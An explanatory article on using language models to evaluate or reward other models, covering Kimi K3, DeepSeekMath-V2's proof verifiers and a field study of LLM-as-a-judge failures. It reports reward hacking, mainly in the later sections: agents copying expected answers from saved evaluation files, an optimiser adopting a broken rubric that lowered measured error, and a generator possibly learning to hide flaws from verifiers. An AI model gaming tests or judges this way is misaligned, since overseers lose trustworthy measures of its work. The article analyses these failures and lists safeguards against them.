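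The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, but not self-critique. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter article on the full report, codepointer writes that a web project earns no reward if it fails to build or fakes the requested result. Judges score a copy of the finished sandbox so they cannot alter the original.

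Moonshot trained nine versions of K3 with reinforcement learning, then used them as teachers to distill into one student model. The student generates its own rollouts, and each token's reward depends on how much more probability the relevant teacher assigns it than the student does. Self-distillation uses a similar signal, but here the teachers' weights are separate from the student's.

### Proofs and the model's assessment of them

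Many mathematical proofs have no final answer for a program to check, and even a correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to grade proofs and used its scores as the reward for writing them.

Mathematicians first marked a sample of model-written proofs. A complete proof got 1, a proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict its mark. If the expert's mark is $s$ and the prediction is $s'$, the reward is

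$$1 - |s' - s|.$$

A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof a mark of 0 but inventing the flaw. So the mathematicians also marked the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those marks to train a meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the predicted mark, and its score multiplies the verifier's reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted marks stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to satisfy the meta-verifier.

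The next step was to train a generator to write proofs. When the generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment as well as good proofs. For a response in the right format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m,$$

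where $s$ is now the verifier's mark for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own mark, and $m$ is the score for the written self-assessment. The table shows the reward when $m = 1$.

| Verifier's mark | Generator gives itself 0 | Generator gives itself 0.5 | Generator gives itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

In Africa and Ting's experiment, a higher self-grade always earned more reward. Here the generator earns more by reporting an error that the verifier also finds, and more still by fixing it. But its self-grade is compared with the verifier's mark, which may be wrong. If the verifier misses a flaw and awards 1, a generator that gives itself 0 because of that flaw loses 0.24 in reward.

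The generator starts each round as a copy of the verifier, and the two have separate weights once the generator begins training. Before the next round, fine-tuning combines proof writing and proof checking in one model, which becomes the next verifier's starting point. In the most demanding tests, a single model wrote and checked the proofs.

Human marking decreased as training went on. In the last two rounds, the verifier analysed each new proof several times, and meta-verification checked the errors it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark were sound, the proof received that mark. If no analysis found a real error, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures.

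Repeating the analysis does not help with a kind of flaw that the verifier never detects. A proof with such a flaw gets full marks, and training teaches the next verifier to accept it.

The best evidence that the whole system works comes from its solutions to competition problems, which mathematicians marked. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the highest human score was 90. For these tests, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

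The evidence for self-assessment alone is weaker. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 Olympiad, revising a proof up to seven times raised its mark from the final verifier, and the proofs that the generator rated highest received above-average marks. But the generator had been trained to satisfy a verifier, so it might have learned to write errors that verifiers miss.

### Missing comparisons

Neither Moonshot nor Shao and colleagues report training a model with and without self-evaluation while keeping everything else the same. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot also changed the training data, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the way the model handles images, so the model's benchmark scores can't show how much the judges contributed. Anthropic's comparison of revisions with and without critiques is more informative, but it covers only one step of Constitutional AI.

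A controlled comparison at this scale could require repeating an expensive training run. Developers also have little reason to describe a self-evaluation method that they tried and dropped. Their reports therefore show that self-evaluation can be part of a successful system, but not how often it helps or fails.

### Failures in a working system

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field study from September 2026, mostly describes failures. The developers ran agents that reviewed contracts, legal compliance and code. An optimiser rewrote the agents' prompts, a judge scored the results, and the system kept changes that did not lower the score. Every role used one of two models from the same proprietary family, so some roles shared weights. The loop changed only the prompts and left the weights fixed.

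*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* groups the failures into four classes. The paper counts eleven failures, although its list has twelve entries.

| Class | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | 4 | The judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained real passwords and hid its own errors |
| Scoring program and metrics | 3 | The program replaced missing scores with a default of 3 |
| Wrong reference answers | 2 | A data-loading error marked contracts that broke the rules as compliant |
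| Reward hacking | 3 | Agents copied answers from saved files |

Some of these faults became worse once the optimiser responded to them. In one run, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, after which the judge returned no usable scores and the program recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. In another run, agents correctly reported missing tax clauses but were marked wrong because the reference answers were faulty. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agents' prompt.

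The clearest case of reward hacking involved a set of 47 contract-analysis tasks. The agents could read files, and their workspace contained saved results from earlier evaluations. They copied the expected answers from those results and scored 47 out of 47. In a clean sandbox, without the saved results or file tools, agents scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%). On five other sets of tasks, agents that read the answers also scored 100%, while scores in clean sandboxes ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

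The developers discovered the cheating because one reference answer required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, a conclusion no honest analysis would reach.

The 68.1% that the developers describe as the agents' true capability may be too low, because the clean sandbox also removed file tools that could have had legitimate uses. In one clean test, four tasks timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to read a file the agent could not open. All four succeeded after the developers rewrote it.

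They recommend five safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement:

1. Run agents in a sandbox without saved answers or unnecessary tools.
2. Give the models that diagnose failures, propose changes and review them no tools and no memory of earlier rounds.
3. Have a program reject changes that are too large, break the required format, or tell the agent to look for outside files. A model's approval cannot override this rejection.
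4. Set some test cases aside at the start, and show the system only the overall score on them.
5. Include a case that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Over about 50 rounds, the developers counted 13 rejected or reversed changes. Six were prompts that passed the program's checks and a model's review but then lowered the measured score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Testing was therefore an important safeguard, but on some contract tasks a language model still decided whether each answer passed. The 13 also include the placeholder rubric, although the developers say elsewhere that a person caught that failure after the system had adopted it.

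Asking the judge for its reasons before its score also helped, raising exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. The gain was only five of 54 code directories, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

The developers' best evidence that the optimiser made real improvements comes from a set of 100 tasks. The agents' score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 tasks used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 set aside. The second gain is two tasks, and rerunning a test unchanged could shift the result by one task.
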